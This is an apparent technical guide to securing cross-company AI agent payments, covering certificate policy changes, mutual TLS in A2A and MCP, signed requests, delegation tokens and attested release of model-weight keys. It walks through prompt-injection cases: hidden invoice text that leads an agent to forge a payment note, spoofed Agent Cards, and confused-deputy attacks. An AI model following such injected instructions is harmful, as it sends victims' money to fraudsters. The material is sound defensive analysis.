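Chrome uses the list only to authenticate servers, so Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every CA hierarchy on the list to serve only that purpose. A hierarchy is a root CA together with the subordinate CAs that sign certificates on its behalf. The policy's stated aim is simpler infrastructure. Single-purpose hierarchies also let browser makers tighten their rules without considering payment terminals, email systems and other software that would otherwise depend on the same root.

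Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* traces the change to version 1.6 of the policy, from February 2025. That version set a deadline of 15 June 2026, which some older guides still give for all certificates. Under version 1.8, dated 5 February 2026, subordinate CAs disclosed on or after 15 June 2026 may be certified only for server authentication, while the deadline for certificates that CAs issue to their customers is 15 March 2027. If Chrome finds a hierarchy that breaks these rules, it will set a cut-off date 90 days later and stop trusting certificates issued after that date.

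CAs are stopping on different dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2026 | Let's Encrypt limits client-authentication certificates to customers who already use them |
| 15 June 2026 | Chrome requires newly disclosed subordinate CAs to serve only server authentication |
| 8 July 2026 | Let's Encrypt's extension for those existing customers ends |
| 1 March 2027 | DigiCert's period for including client authentication in public certificates ends |
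| 15 March 2027 | Chrome requires all newly issued public certificates to allow only server authentication |

Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit CA that issues free certificates. Its *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) attributes the decision to Chrome's requirements and adds that a private CA is better for many uses of client certificates. The DigiCert date comes from *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates*, which DigiCert updated in May 2026 after Google extended its deadline.

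Sources disagree about who made the rule, but Chrome's own policy supports attributing it to Chrome's programme. Jason Soroko does so in *Client Authentication Deprecation Date Moves Out*, an episode of the CA Sectigo's podcast Root Causes, and says the rule does not come from the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets baseline rules for public certificates. SSL.com calls it a Forum requirement. The difference matters for planning because Google can move the date without a Forum vote, as it has already done once.

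For a company whose agents use public client certificates, the failure will probably come at a renewal, because an existing certificate remains valid until its end date. A 90-day certificate that Let's Encrypt issued on 8 July 2026, for example, would have expired around 6 October. At renewal, the software installs a new certificate that allows only server authentication. The buyer's website works as before, but the payments agent rejects the invoice agent because the new certificate fails the check on permitted use.

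The payments company could restore the connection by turning that check off. Exact name checks would still keep strangers out, but anyone who stole the private key of the buyer's web server could use it as a client credential wherever the payments company accepts that server's name. Moving the invoice agent to a private CA keeps server and client authentication separate.

Chrome's policy doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover client certificates or private CAs. The two sides of a TLS connection don't need to use the same CA, so the payments agent can keep its public server certificate and still accept client certificates issued by the buyer's private CA.

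Companies that don't want to exchange bundles with every partner can use a CA outside the browsers' system. DigiCert's *CA/Browser Forum 11-20-2025* (2025) recommends the X9 PKI, which is named after a standards body for the US financial industry, and reports that the Chrome team also called it a good alternative for mutual TLS. DigiCert sells X9 certificates, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them. A payments company with thousands of customers may still find a common CA under industry rules easier to manage than thousands of bundles. But as with any shared CA, the operator could certify a false agent for any member.

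### Mutual TLS in A2A and MCP

The two agents also need a common format for their requests. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol created by Google and now run by the Linux Foundation, provides one. According to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, version 1.0.0 appeared on 12 March 2026.

An agent that accepts A2A requests publishes an Agent Card, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines as a document that describes the agent's identity, skills, web address and authentication requirements. The requirements can include mutual TLS, but don't have to. ra2a, a software library that follows the A2A definitions, lists five authentication methods: API keys, HTTP authentication such as bearer tokens, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS. The payments company could therefore use A2A correctly and still accept a static API key.

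A2A also leaves the certificates to the two companies. *How to enhance Agent2Agent (A2A) security* (Cano Gabarda, 2025) explains that agents obtain their credentials outside the protocol and that the server validates each request. If a card requires mutual TLS, the invoice agent knows it needs a certificate, but the companies still have to choose one of the three trust arrangements.

The documentation for Certified, a tool for managing certificates, contains an example card for a computing service at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The card requires both a certificate from the laboratory's CA and a biscuit, a signed token that specifies what the client may do. A client with only a valid certificate is authenticated but cannot act. The card identifies the laboratory's CA only in a written description, so an engineer has to read that description and install the right certificate.

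A fraudster could replace the payments agent's Agent Card with one that directs the invoice agent to another server and requires an API key instead of a certificate. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, calls an unsigned card "a suggestion" and cites earlier security analysis that identified spoofed cards as a threat. A2A supports signatures on cards, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from the gateway vendor API7, cautions that a valid signature identifies the signer and doesn't show that the agent is safe. If the buyer stores the payments agent's SPIFFE ID and the requirement for mutual TLS in the harness's own settings, a false card could interrupt payments but not redirect them.

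An A2A client can request a list of its tasks, such as its pending payments. The A2A Protocol specification requires the server to return only the tasks that the authenticated client may see. If the payments server records only that a client had a valid certificate, it cannot apply this rule, and the buyer's expenses agent could read the invoice agent's payments. The server therefore has to pass the name from the certificate to the code that looks up tasks.

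The second is push notifications. A payment may take a day to clear, so the invoice agent can give the payments agent a web address for updates. When the payment clears, the payments agent connects to that address as the TLS client, and the buyer's software acts as the server. If the buyer requires mutual TLS here too, the payments agent needs a certificate that allows client authentication. A single public certificate could once allow both server and client authentication. The payments company now needs a second certificate for notifications, and may not find out until the updates stop arriving.

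According to Diagrid's summary of the protocol, A2A requires HTTPS for all production traffic, with TLS 1.2 or later. Two companies that want to keep their agents' names private should require TLS 1.3, the newest version.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds its authorization for remote servers on OAuth. The client sends an access token, normally a bearer token, in the header of each request. A company that controls both the agent and the tool server can run MCP over mutual TLS without changing the messages, because TLS works underneath the protocol. OAuth has an extension that binds an access token to the client's certificate, much as DPoP binds one to a key. The server then accepts the token only over a connection the client has authenticated with that certificate.

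### A genuine agent with an injected request

Suppose the two companies have set all of this up correctly. They have exchanged trust bundles, the payments agent requires a client certificate, and its software checks the exact name and the payment limit on every request. The payments company also holds the first payment to any new account for two days.

A fraudster who poses as a supplier sends the buyer an invoice for $6,200 with new bank details. The fraudster also hides text in the invoice instructing the invoice agent to add a note to its payment request, saying that the buyer has confirmed the new account by phone and that the payments agent should release the money today. The model follows the instruction and calls the payment tool with the amount, the new account number and the note.

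The harness opens a connection, and both agents send certificates and valid signatures. The payments agent finds the name `spiffe://buyer.example/finance/invoice-agent` on its list. TLS delivers the request exactly as the invoice agent sent it, including the fraudster's note, and the amount is within the limit.

The note is now in the context of the payments agent's model. It is more convincing than it was in the original email, because it now comes from an authenticated customer instead of an unknown sender. *A2A security*, a guide from the API vendor Tyk, warns about this type of attack, in which the harmful instruction is in the message itself, not in how it is sent. If the model can waive the two-day hold, it may do so.

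The payments company can prevent this by enforcing the hold in ordinary code that ignores the note and accepting a waiver only from a person at the buyer, through a channel the invoice agent cannot use.

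## Carrying identity and authority past the first connection

Mutual TLS proves identity only between the two ends of a single connection, and one payment may need several connections. Suppose Maria, who works in the buyer's finance department, tells the invoice agent to pay a $480 invoice. The payments company receives all outside requests through an API gateway, a server that filters requests and passes them to internal services. The request takes this path:

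Maria → invoice agent → gateway → payments agent → bank API

The gateway has to decrypt a request to inspect it, so the invoice agent's TLS connection ends there. The gateway opens a second connection to the payments agent, which opens a third to the bank.

| Connection | Client name the recipient sees in TLS | What TLS does not tell the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent to gateway | The invoice agent | That Maria asked for the payment |
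| Gateway to payments agent | The gateway | Which customer's agent sent the request |
| Payments agent to bank API | The payments agent | That the invoice agent or Maria had any part in it |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) consider mutual TLS alone insufficient because the original caller is not visible past the first server that ends the TLS connection. Their paper, *AI Identity*, reviews about 80 sources on identity for agents and does not test this claim experimentally, but the claim follows from the handshake, in which the client's signature covers a connection to one particular server. Kasselman and colleagues describe the same problem with load balancers, service meshes and some serverless platforms.

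As a workaround, companies often have the gateway copy the name from the client's certificate into a request header. The payments agent then has to trust whatever the header contains, so an intruder on the gateway can impersonate any customer. A misconfigured gateway may also let a customer send that header itself. This risk may be acceptable inside one company, but the bank has less reason to accept it because it would be relying on another company's gateway.

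### Signing the request itself

A signature sent with the request stays with it past the gateway. The IETF's WIMSE working group is developing two ways to sign requests. Both use a Workload Identity Token (WIT), a signed token that contains the agent's name, its public key and an expiry time. The buyer's identity system can issue a WIT much as it would a certificate. The harness signs each request with the matching private key, and without that key a stolen WIT is useless, just as a stolen certificate would be.

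Salowey and Sheffer (2026), in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures*, have the sender sign the important parts of an HTTP request, the format that web services use. For Maria's payment, the harness would sign text that looks roughly like this:

```
"@method": POST
"@path": /payments
"@query": ?
"workload-identity-token": [the invoice agent's WIT]
"content-type": application/json
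"content-digest": [hash of the body]
"@signature-params": [names of the parts above];
    created=[10:05]; expires=[10:10]; nonce=[random value];
    tag="wimse-workload-to-workload";
    wimse-aud="payments-agent"; wimse-sign-response
```

The body contains the amount and the supplier's account number. The payments agent validates the WIT, checks the signature, and recomputes the hash of the body. If the gateway changes $480 to $4,800, the hashes differ. If it also replaces the hash, the signature check fails.

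Salowey and Sheffer leave the host name out of the signature because gateways and load balancers often rewrite it, which would make verification fail. The `wimse-aud` value names the intended recipient instead. Some other headers may also be unsigned, so the payments agent shouldn't base a payment decision on them.

*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) describes a simpler approach, in which the harness creates a small signed token for the request and sends it with the WIT. This proof token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the WIT. If the request includes other tokens about the user or the transaction, the proof token contains their hashes too.

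The proof token doesn't cover the body, so a dishonest gateway could raise the amount and the token would still pass every check. Campbell and Schwenkschuster acknowledge that it gives no protection from an actively malicious intermediary. It doesn't cover the HTTP method either, although Otsuka and colleagues describe it as if it did. But the token uses a common format, and it isn't tied to HTTP, so a company could use it between programs that communicate through message queues.

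When the request passes through the gateway, the methods compare as follows:

| What the gateway does | Mutual TLS on each connection | Proof token | Signed HTTP request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the request unchanged | Payments agent sees the gateway's name | Payments agent sees the invoice agent's name | Payments agent sees the invoice agent's name |
| Changes the amount | Undetected | Undetected | Detected |
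| Sends the request to a different company | Undetected | Detected | Detected |
| Sends the same request twice within minutes | Undetected | Detected if the recipient remembers identifiers | Detected if the recipient remembers nonces |
| Returns a false confirmation | Undetected | Undetected | Detected if the agent required a signed reply |
| Reads the bank details | Possible | Possible | Possible |

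The last row is one reason neither method replaces TLS. Signing a message doesn't encrypt it, so both drafts still require an encrypted connection to a server that has proved its identity. If the buyer also wants to hide the bank details from the gateway, the harness has to encrypt them separately for the payments agent.

A signed request also provides the evidence missing from mutual TLS. The payments company can store the request, the WIT and the signature, and later show a third party that someone with the invoice agent's private key signed the amount and account number. The buyer could still argue that someone had stolen the key.

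The signature draft reached revision 08 in October 2026 and lists two implementations. The proof token draft reached revision 02 in August. Both could still change, but Otsuka and colleagues cite a production deployment that uses SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together at the financial technology company Block.

### Limits on replay and relay

Anyone who can read traffic at the gateway can copy a signed request and send it again. Campbell and Schwenkschuster forbid software to log complete proof tokens by default, because someone could collect them from the logs and reuse them.

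Both drafts limit replay with a short lifetime, typically minutes. In Salowey and Sheffer's example, the request signature expires after five minutes. They also require a different nonce for every message, a value with at least 64 bits of randomness. The payments agent can store the nonces it has seen and reject a repeat.

Remembering nonces is optional in the draft, and it can fail when a service runs on several machines. If the payments company runs four copies of its agent and each remembers only the nonces it has received, an attacker may be able to send a copied request to each of the other three. The unique payment identifiers that catch repeated early data also help here, if all four copies check them in a shared database and the harness puts them in the signed body, where the attacker can't change them.

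Relaying a request means sending it to someone other than the intended recipient. Suppose the buyer uses two payments companies, and a dishonest employee at one forwards the invoice agent's signed request to the other. The second company sees the other company's name in `wimse-aud` and refuses to pay. This works only if the names are specific, because if the agent had written "payments" for both companies, the second would have accepted the request.

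The recipient must also compare the name with a value in its own settings. Both drafts forbid taking the expected name from the request's Host header, because whoever relays the request can write anything there.

Replies need protection too, because a compromised gateway could discard the payment request and send back "payment scheduled". With `wimse-sign-response`, the harness rejects any reply that the payments agent has not signed. The signed reply repeats the request's nonce, so the gateway cannot substitute a genuine confirmation from another payment. Without `wimse-sign-response`, the harness has to accept unsigned replies, including any whose signature the gateway removed.

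### Binding an access token to a key

A signature identifies the caller, but the payments agent also has to determine what the caller may do. For this, services often use an OAuth access token issued by an authorization server. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so the gateway could use it as easily as the invoice agent could. Two standards prevent this by putting a fingerprint of the client's key or certificate in the token.

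Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *RFC 8705*, tie the token to the client's certificate. The authorization server adds this value to the token:

x5t#S256 = SHA-256(client's certificate)

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short fingerprint. When the invoice agent uses the token over mutual TLS, the server computes the hash of the certificate on that connection and compares it with the hash in the token. A thief who has only the token can't open a connection with the right certificate.

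DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) ties the token to a public key instead. For every request, the client signs a proof containing the HTTP method, address, time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The server checks the signature and compares the key's fingerprint with the one in the token. As with the WIMSE proof token, the signature does not cover the request body.

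The gateway has to check a certificate-bound token itself, because the payments agent receives the gateway's certificate, which doesn't match the hash in the token. A DPoP proof travels in a header, so the payments agent can check it directly if it has the address that the invoice agent signed.

### When a new certificate invalidates the token

Frequent certificate renewal can break certificate-bound tokens. Suppose SPIRE's node program gives the invoice agent a new certificate every hour, and access tokens also last an hour:

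- 9:00. The node program delivers certificate A.
- 9:40. The harness gets an access token that contains the hash of certificate A and expires at 10:40.
- 10:00. The node program delivers certificate B, with a new private key.
- 10:05. The harness opens a new connection with certificate B. The server finds the hash of certificate A in the token and refuses the request, although the token has 35 minutes left.

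This fault is easy to mistake for a network problem because some requests succeed while others fail. A connection that the harness opened before 10:00 still works, since the server associates it with certificate A. Keeping the same private key wouldn't help, because the hash covers the whole certificate, including its dates.

The harness should request a new token whenever it receives a new certificate, then switch to both at the same time. That adds 24 token requests a day, which is negligible. Refresh tokens, which let a client get new access tokens without asking the user, need more care because a server can also bind them to a certificate. If the refresh token stops working at 10:00, Maria may have to approve the agent's access again. The authorization server can avoid this if it identifies the agent by the name in its certificate instead of by the exact certificate.

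DPoP avoids the problem if the harness uses a separate key for it. Signing the DPoP proofs with the SPIRE key, which changes every hour, causes the same failure. A separate key is more convenient, but the buyer has to protect it, and it isn't backed by a certificate.

### Recording who asked and who acts

Binding a token to the invoice agent's key doesn't let the payments company know that the agent is acting for Maria. If the agent uses Maria's own token, the log shows her name and nothing about the agent. Otsuka and colleagues call this impersonation and object that it destroys accountability. They cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and another 45.6% ran agents on shared API keys.

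*RFC 8693* defines token exchange, a way to trade one token for another at an authorization server. The invoice agent sends the server Maria's token and its own credential. The server checks both and returns a new token with Maria in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in a separate `act` (actor) field. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Maria, so the buyer has to configure the server to record the actor.

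Maria may not be at her computer when the agent needs her approval. The CIBA standard lets the authorization server send a prompt to her phone and issue the token after she accepts. Kasselman and colleagues warn that clicking "OK" in the agent's own window is not authorization by itself, and that the authorization server must make the final decision. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that individual approvals can keep up with agents. For an agent that handles 200 invoices a day, a standing limit is more practical than 200 prompts.

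### A $500 limit at each hop

Suppose Maria lets the invoice agent pay approved suppliers up to $500 per payment. In the simplified tokens below, `payee` and `max_usd` are example names, `key` stands for the fingerprint of the holder's key, and a number replaces Maria's name so that other companies don't learn it.

The first token gives the invoice agent Maria's permission:

```json
{
  "sub": "buyer-user-4821",
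  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://buyer.example/finance/invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "buyer-authorization-server",
  "payee": "any approved supplier",
  "max_usd": 500,
  "exp": "10:40",
  "key": "invoice-agent-key"
}
```

For the $480 invoice, the agent exchanges it for a token that the payments agent will accept:

```json
{
  "sub": "buyer-user-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://buyer.example/finance/invoice-agent" },
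  "aud": "payments-agent",
  "payee": "supplier-217",
  "max_usd": 480,
  "exp": "10:10",
  "key": "invoice-agent-key"
}
```

The gateway forwards this token but cannot use it, because it doesn't have the invoice agent's private key. The payments agent then obtains a token for the bank:

```json
{
  "sub": "buyer-user-4821",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://payments.example/payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://buyer.example/finance/invoice-agent" }
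  },
  "aud": "bank-api",
  "payee": "supplier-217",
  "max_usd": 480,
  "exp": "10:07",
  "key": "payments-agent-key"
}
```

The last two exchanges cross company boundaries. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that an agent first get a signed grant from its own company's authorization server, then present it to the other company's server, which issues the access token. Each company must therefore decide whose grants to accept, much as it decides whose certificates to trust.

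Inside the payments company, several small services may handle the request. Passing the same access token among them would give an attacker more places to steal it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging it for a transaction token, which contains the details of one payment. A service that received the transaction token for $480 could not use it for a different amount.

The bank can read the invoice agent's name in the third token, but can't verify independently that the agent took part. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that token exchange allows this nesting of earlier actors but doesn't define common rules for checking it. A previous version of their IETF draft calls these actors "informational only". The draft proposes six ways to record the chain, which differ in how much they reveal and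 how strongly they prove the chain. Otsuka and colleagues also found no production-ready standard that lets every service trace a chain back to the person who authorised it.

Drafts differ even on which token field should name the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in `client_id` and the user's in `sub`. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications don't represent delegated actors consistently across token types. His proposal to the IETF reserves `client_id` for the registered application and puts the acting agent in `act`. Two companies that follow different drafts could misread each other's tokens, even if each token is correct under its own draft.

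### Authority that can only narrow

Each token in the example allows no more than the one before it. For consecutive tokens *n* and *n* + 1, the authorization server should check that:

max_usd(*n* + 1) ≤ max_usd(*n*)

payees(*n* + 1) ⊆ payees(*n*)

exp(*n* + 1) ≤ exp(*n*)

If a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the agent request a token for $5,000, the server refuses because the amount exceeds Maria's $500 limit, whether or not the model detects the fraud.

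The server has to interpret both tokens to compare them. Otsuka and colleagues identify this as a practical obstacle, because services have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If one company's field means $500 per payment and the other's means $500 per day, or one limit is in euros, the server can't compare the numbers directly. The companies have to agree on the meaning of each field in advance.

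Some token formats let the holder narrow a token without asking a server. In a macaroon, each restriction goes into a chain of authentication codes:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, original grant)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "at most $500")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "supplier 217 only")

Only the issuing service has the secret *K*. The invoice agent has *s*₁, so it can add the supplier restriction, compute *s*₂ and pass the new token to a helper. The helper can add more restrictions, but it can't remove the supplier restriction because it can't calculate *s*₁ from *s*₂. The service checks the token by recomputing the whole chain from *K*, so another company can't check it without *K*. Biscuits, the tokens in the Oak Ridge example, use public-key signatures, so they don't have this limitation.

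Narrowing each token doesn't limit the tokens' combined use. If the invoice agent starts two helpers and gives each a $500 token, every hop follows the rule, but together the helpers can spend $1,000. One helper may also be able to make several $480 payments before its token expires. The payments company needs to keep a running total for Maria's original grant, so every token derived from it should carry the same grant identifier.

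### The broker in *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built and tested a broker that combines narrowing, key binding and checks outside the model. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs. On that assumption, a safe system is one in which the agent still can't exceed the authority someone gave it. Their paper, dated 31 August 2026, tests four attacks:

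- Confused deputy. Injected text makes an authorised agent use its authority for the attacker.
- Token theft. The attacker copies a token and uses it from another machine.
- Privilege escalation. Injected text makes the agent request or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- Compromised sub-agent. The attacker takes over a helper that has more authority than its task requires.

They ran each attack against two systems. In the default runtime, which they wrote to imitate common practice, the main agent has one broad bearer token and passes it unchanged to its helpers and tools. The model decides which actions are acceptable. The second system adds a broker, about 160 lines of Python, between agents and tools. At each delegation, the broker issues a short-lived token with fewer permissions, tied to the receiving agent's identity. Before each tool call, it checks that the token has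 a valid authentication code and hasn't been revoked, that the right agent is using it, and that its restrictions allow the action.

| Test | Default runtime | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Four attacks | All succeeded | All blocked |
| Actions open to a compromised helper, out of 8,100 | 8,100 | 1.5 on average |
| Attacks on the broker's own design | Not applicable | All 11 blocked |
| Random and altered tokens accepted | Not applicable | 0 of 200,000 |
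| Time per decision | Not applicable | About 2.6 microseconds |

These results show that the broker's logic works in the cases its developers tried, but they are less impressive than they look. The default runtime had no controls, so the attacks were bound to succeed. The average of 1.5 actions depends on the tasks that Dantuluri and Sundi chose to delegate, and the 8,100 on the size of the environment they created. They acknowledge that the ratio depends on these choices and emphasise instead that the helper's reach doesn't grow with the environment. Trying the 200,000 tokens could reveal a crude programming error, but random guesses have practically no chance against a sound authentication code.

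The claim to have blocked the confused deputy holds only for actions outside the agent's grant. Like any other broker, this one would let through a fraudulent invoice within Maria's limit. In one further test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity also used a stolen token successfully. The design relies on the identity system to keep impostors out, which Dantuluri and Sundi state as an assumption.

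The speed is also a best case, because the broker was measured on a laptop, without the network hop to a separate machine. This broker checks tokens with a single secret, so two companies couldn't verify each other's tokens without sharing it. The payments company and the bank would need public-key signatures.

The tests used no live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to any of the agent frameworks they examined. A real deployment would also have to translate each tool call into the simple actions that the broker can process, and a mistake in that translation could let an attack through. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

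Dantuluri and Sundi's finding about existing frameworks is easier to check. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents. None of the three limited a hijacked agent's tool calls by default. They report that a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. The MCP specification did somewhat better because it ties each token to one server and has the server check it, but it doesn't narrow authority from one agent to the next. The paper's ratings are rough, and its two tables disagree about MCP's coverage of key rotation, revocation and audit.

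Many deployed servers fall short of even the MCP specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study in which Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 remote MCP servers offered their tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 servers they tested that used OAuth.

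## Encrypting model weights and releasing the key to a verified machine

The credentials discussed so far control what the invoice agent can do at other companies. The agent also depends on its model's weights, which the buyer has to put on a GPU machine that the cloud provider owns.

Weights are harder to protect than the accounting key. The key is a short string that a broker can hold in memory, whereas the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte and have to sit on ordinary disks. A broker can use the key without showing it to the agent, but the GPU host has to decrypt the weights to run the model. If someone steals the key, the buyer can replace it and make the stolen copy useless, but stolen weights keep working even if the buyer trains a new model.

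### Envelope encryption of one terabyte

AES-GCM is a common method of shared-key encryption. It encrypts data and adds a tag, a short code that reveals any later change. Each operation needs a key and a nonce, here a number that must never repeat under the same key. GCM counts the data in 16-byte blocks with a 32-bit counter, two of whose values are not available for data, so one operation can encrypt at most:

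(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes

That is about 68.7 GB, so one terabyte needs at least 15 operations. Smaller chunks are more practical, because a program should not use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, and it would have to hold a 60 GB chunk in memory until then. The buyer could encrypt the weights as follows:

1. The buyer's build system splits the weights into ten files of 100 GB, and each file into 100 chunks of 1 GB.
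2. It generates a random 32-byte data key for each file.
3. It encrypts each chunk with the file's data key and uses the chunk's number as the nonce. The tag also covers a label such as "invoice model 3, file 4, chunk 17", so nobody can swap two chunks unnoticed.
4. It sends the ten data keys to the buyer's key-management service. There, a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses keys internally without revealing them, encrypts each data key with the key-encryption key.
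5. It stores the ten encrypted data keys beside the files and erases the unencrypted ones.

This is envelope encryption. The tags add 16 bytes per chunk, or 16 KB in total. The next version of the model needs new data keys, because if the buyer reused the old keys and nonces, anyone with both encrypted versions could cancel out the encryption and learn how the two sets of weights differ.

The second layer makes it quick to change the key-encryption key. The HSM decrypts the ten data keys, 320 bytes in total, with the old key and encrypts them with the new one. The terabyte of weights and its copies in other data centres stay unchanged. Without this layer, the buyer would have to re-encrypt every copy, and each would take about 17 minutes at 1 GB per second.

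Replacing the key-encryption key doesn't change the data keys, so it doesn't stop a thief who already has a data key, or one who has the old key-encryption key and a backup of the data keys encrypted with it. In both cases the buyer has to re-encrypt the weights with new data keys, and any encrypted copy the thief has already taken remains readable.

The encrypted files can reach the machine in several ways. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) favours putting them in encrypted container images, because companies already have tools to distribute them. The post describes work in development, not a supported product. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, part of the company's reference architecture for protected models, also allows the host to mount encrypted storage or fetch the files after it starts.

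### Confidential virtual machines

The buyer's software runs in a virtual machine (VM) on the GPU host. The cloud provider's hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, can normally read all of a VM's memory, so an administrator could copy the data keys or the decrypted weights from there.

A confidential VM is a trusted execution environment that contains a whole virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading it. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA introduced a matching mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) and extended it in Blackwell (including the B200 and B300).

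Before sending any keys, the buyer still needs to know that the cloud provider has started a confidential VM with the right software. SPIRE can identify a calling program by querying the operating system, but here the host machine belongs to the cloud provider, which the buyer wants to keep out, so the evidence has to come from the chips.

### Attested key release, step by step

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a model owner can release a key only to an approved machine. With the data keys from the example, the process looks like this:

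1. Preparation. The buyer builds and signs the VM's disk image. It contains the inference server (the program that runs the model), a program that collects evidence, the GPU libraries and little else. Remote login is off. The buyer records the image's measurements, which are hashes of its software and settings, as approved values.
2. Launch. The cloud provider turns on the confidential modes of the CPU and GPU and starts the VM.
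3. Measured boot. Each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a running value: *m*ₙ₊₁ = Hash(*m*ₙ ‖ Hash(next component)). A different kernel, driver or inference server produces a different final value.
4. Challenge. The buyer's verifier sends the VM a fresh nonce.
5. Evidence. The CPU signs a report containing the VM's measurements and the nonce. The GPU signs a separate report about its own firmware and settings.
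6. Comparison. The verifier checks the signatures and the nonce, then compares the reports with the approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or an unapproved GPU state.
7. Release. A key broker asks the key-management service to decrypt the ten data keys, then sends them to the VM over an encrypted channel. The key-encryption key stays in the HSM.
8. Decryption. The VM reads the encrypted weights, checks each tag, decrypts the chunks in protected memory and passes them to the GPU.
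9. Service. The inference server starts accepting requests from the harness.

The nonce prevents the cloud provider from recording evidence from a correctly configured machine and replaying it later from a different one. The nonce alone doesn't ensure that the keys reach the machine that produced the evidence, because an attacker could forward the challenge to a genuine VM and receive the broker's reply themselves. To prevent this, the VM can generate a temporary key pair and include a hash of the public key in the signed report. The broker then encrypts the data keys with that public key, and only the VM has the private key to decrypt them.

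The CPU and GPU reports must also come from the same machine. Otherwise, a dishonest host could combine a real confidential VM with the report of a GPU in another machine. Intel, whose Trust Authority service verifies evidence for customers, considers checking both together more secure than checking the GPU alone, because the GPU's protection relies on the CPU's protected environment to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data passing between the two.

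Much of this work happens only at startup. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation adds no delay to individual requests once the model is running. For the same reason, withdrawing approval doesn't remove the data keys from a running VM, so the buyer has to shut the VM down.

Startup also becomes more likely to fail. If the cloud provider updates the machine's firmware and the VM restarts, the verifier may reject the new version, leaving the invoice agent without a model until someone approves it. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* requires the reference data for the GPU's firmware to be reachable during attestation, and recommends storing a copy in advance for machines without an Internet connection.

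### The encrypted path to the GPU

After the VM decrypts a chunk, the chunk must still cross the connection between the CPU and the GPU, where the host could read it. In most current systems, the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory directly. The GPU driver in the VM and the GPU agree on a session key, and the VM encrypts the chunk again with that key. The VM then places the encrypted chunk in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that both the host and the GPU can read. The GPU fetches the chunk and decrypts it into its own protected memory.

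Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe TDISP, a direct path that uses no bounce buffer and has the hardware encrypt data as it crosses the connection. Both chips and any switch between them must support it.

GPU memory does not need to be encrypted in this design because, according to Red Hat, hardware firewalls block the host from the protected region of that memory. If a model spans several GPUs, Blackwell encrypts the links between them, while Hopper isolates the GPUs as a group and leaves their traffic unencrypted (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*).

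### Who has to be trusted

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what it trusts each party to do and what it withholds from them. It assumes that one company owns the model and another runs it on its own data. In the invoice system, the buyer has both roles:

| Step | Party in NVIDIA's list | In the invoice system | Trusted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and approving the image | Model provider | Buyer | Defining which software may read the weights |
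| Starting the VM | Platform operator | Cloud provider | Correct launch and availability |
| Measuring software and collecting evidence | Confidential-computing software provider | Vendor of the VM software | Correct measurements and patches |
| Signing the evidence | Not listed | NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD | Sound chips and secret signing keys |
| Checking evidence and releasing keys | Key-release authority | Buyer or its contractor | Enforcing the release policy |
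| Sending requests to the model | Application developer and data owner | Buyer's harness and finance teams | Access rules and careful logging |

The cloud provider never needs the weights or the data keys. It can still turn the machine off, a risk NVIDIA accepts. The programmers who maintain the harness don't need the weights either, so the same arrangement can keep the weights from most of the buyer's own employees.

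NVIDIA's list omits the chip makers, although the attestation evidence is only as trustworthy as their hardware and signing keys. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. Outsiders can check this only to a limited extent. NVIDIA has published no full specification, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct how Hopper's confidential mode works from scattered sources and experiments.

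A verifier may also send the GPU's report to NVIDIA's own attestation service, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes. NVIDIA then judges the evidence about a chip it made and firmware it signed. Running the verifier locally gives the buyer more control over the decision, but the buyer still relies on NVIDIA's keys and reference values.

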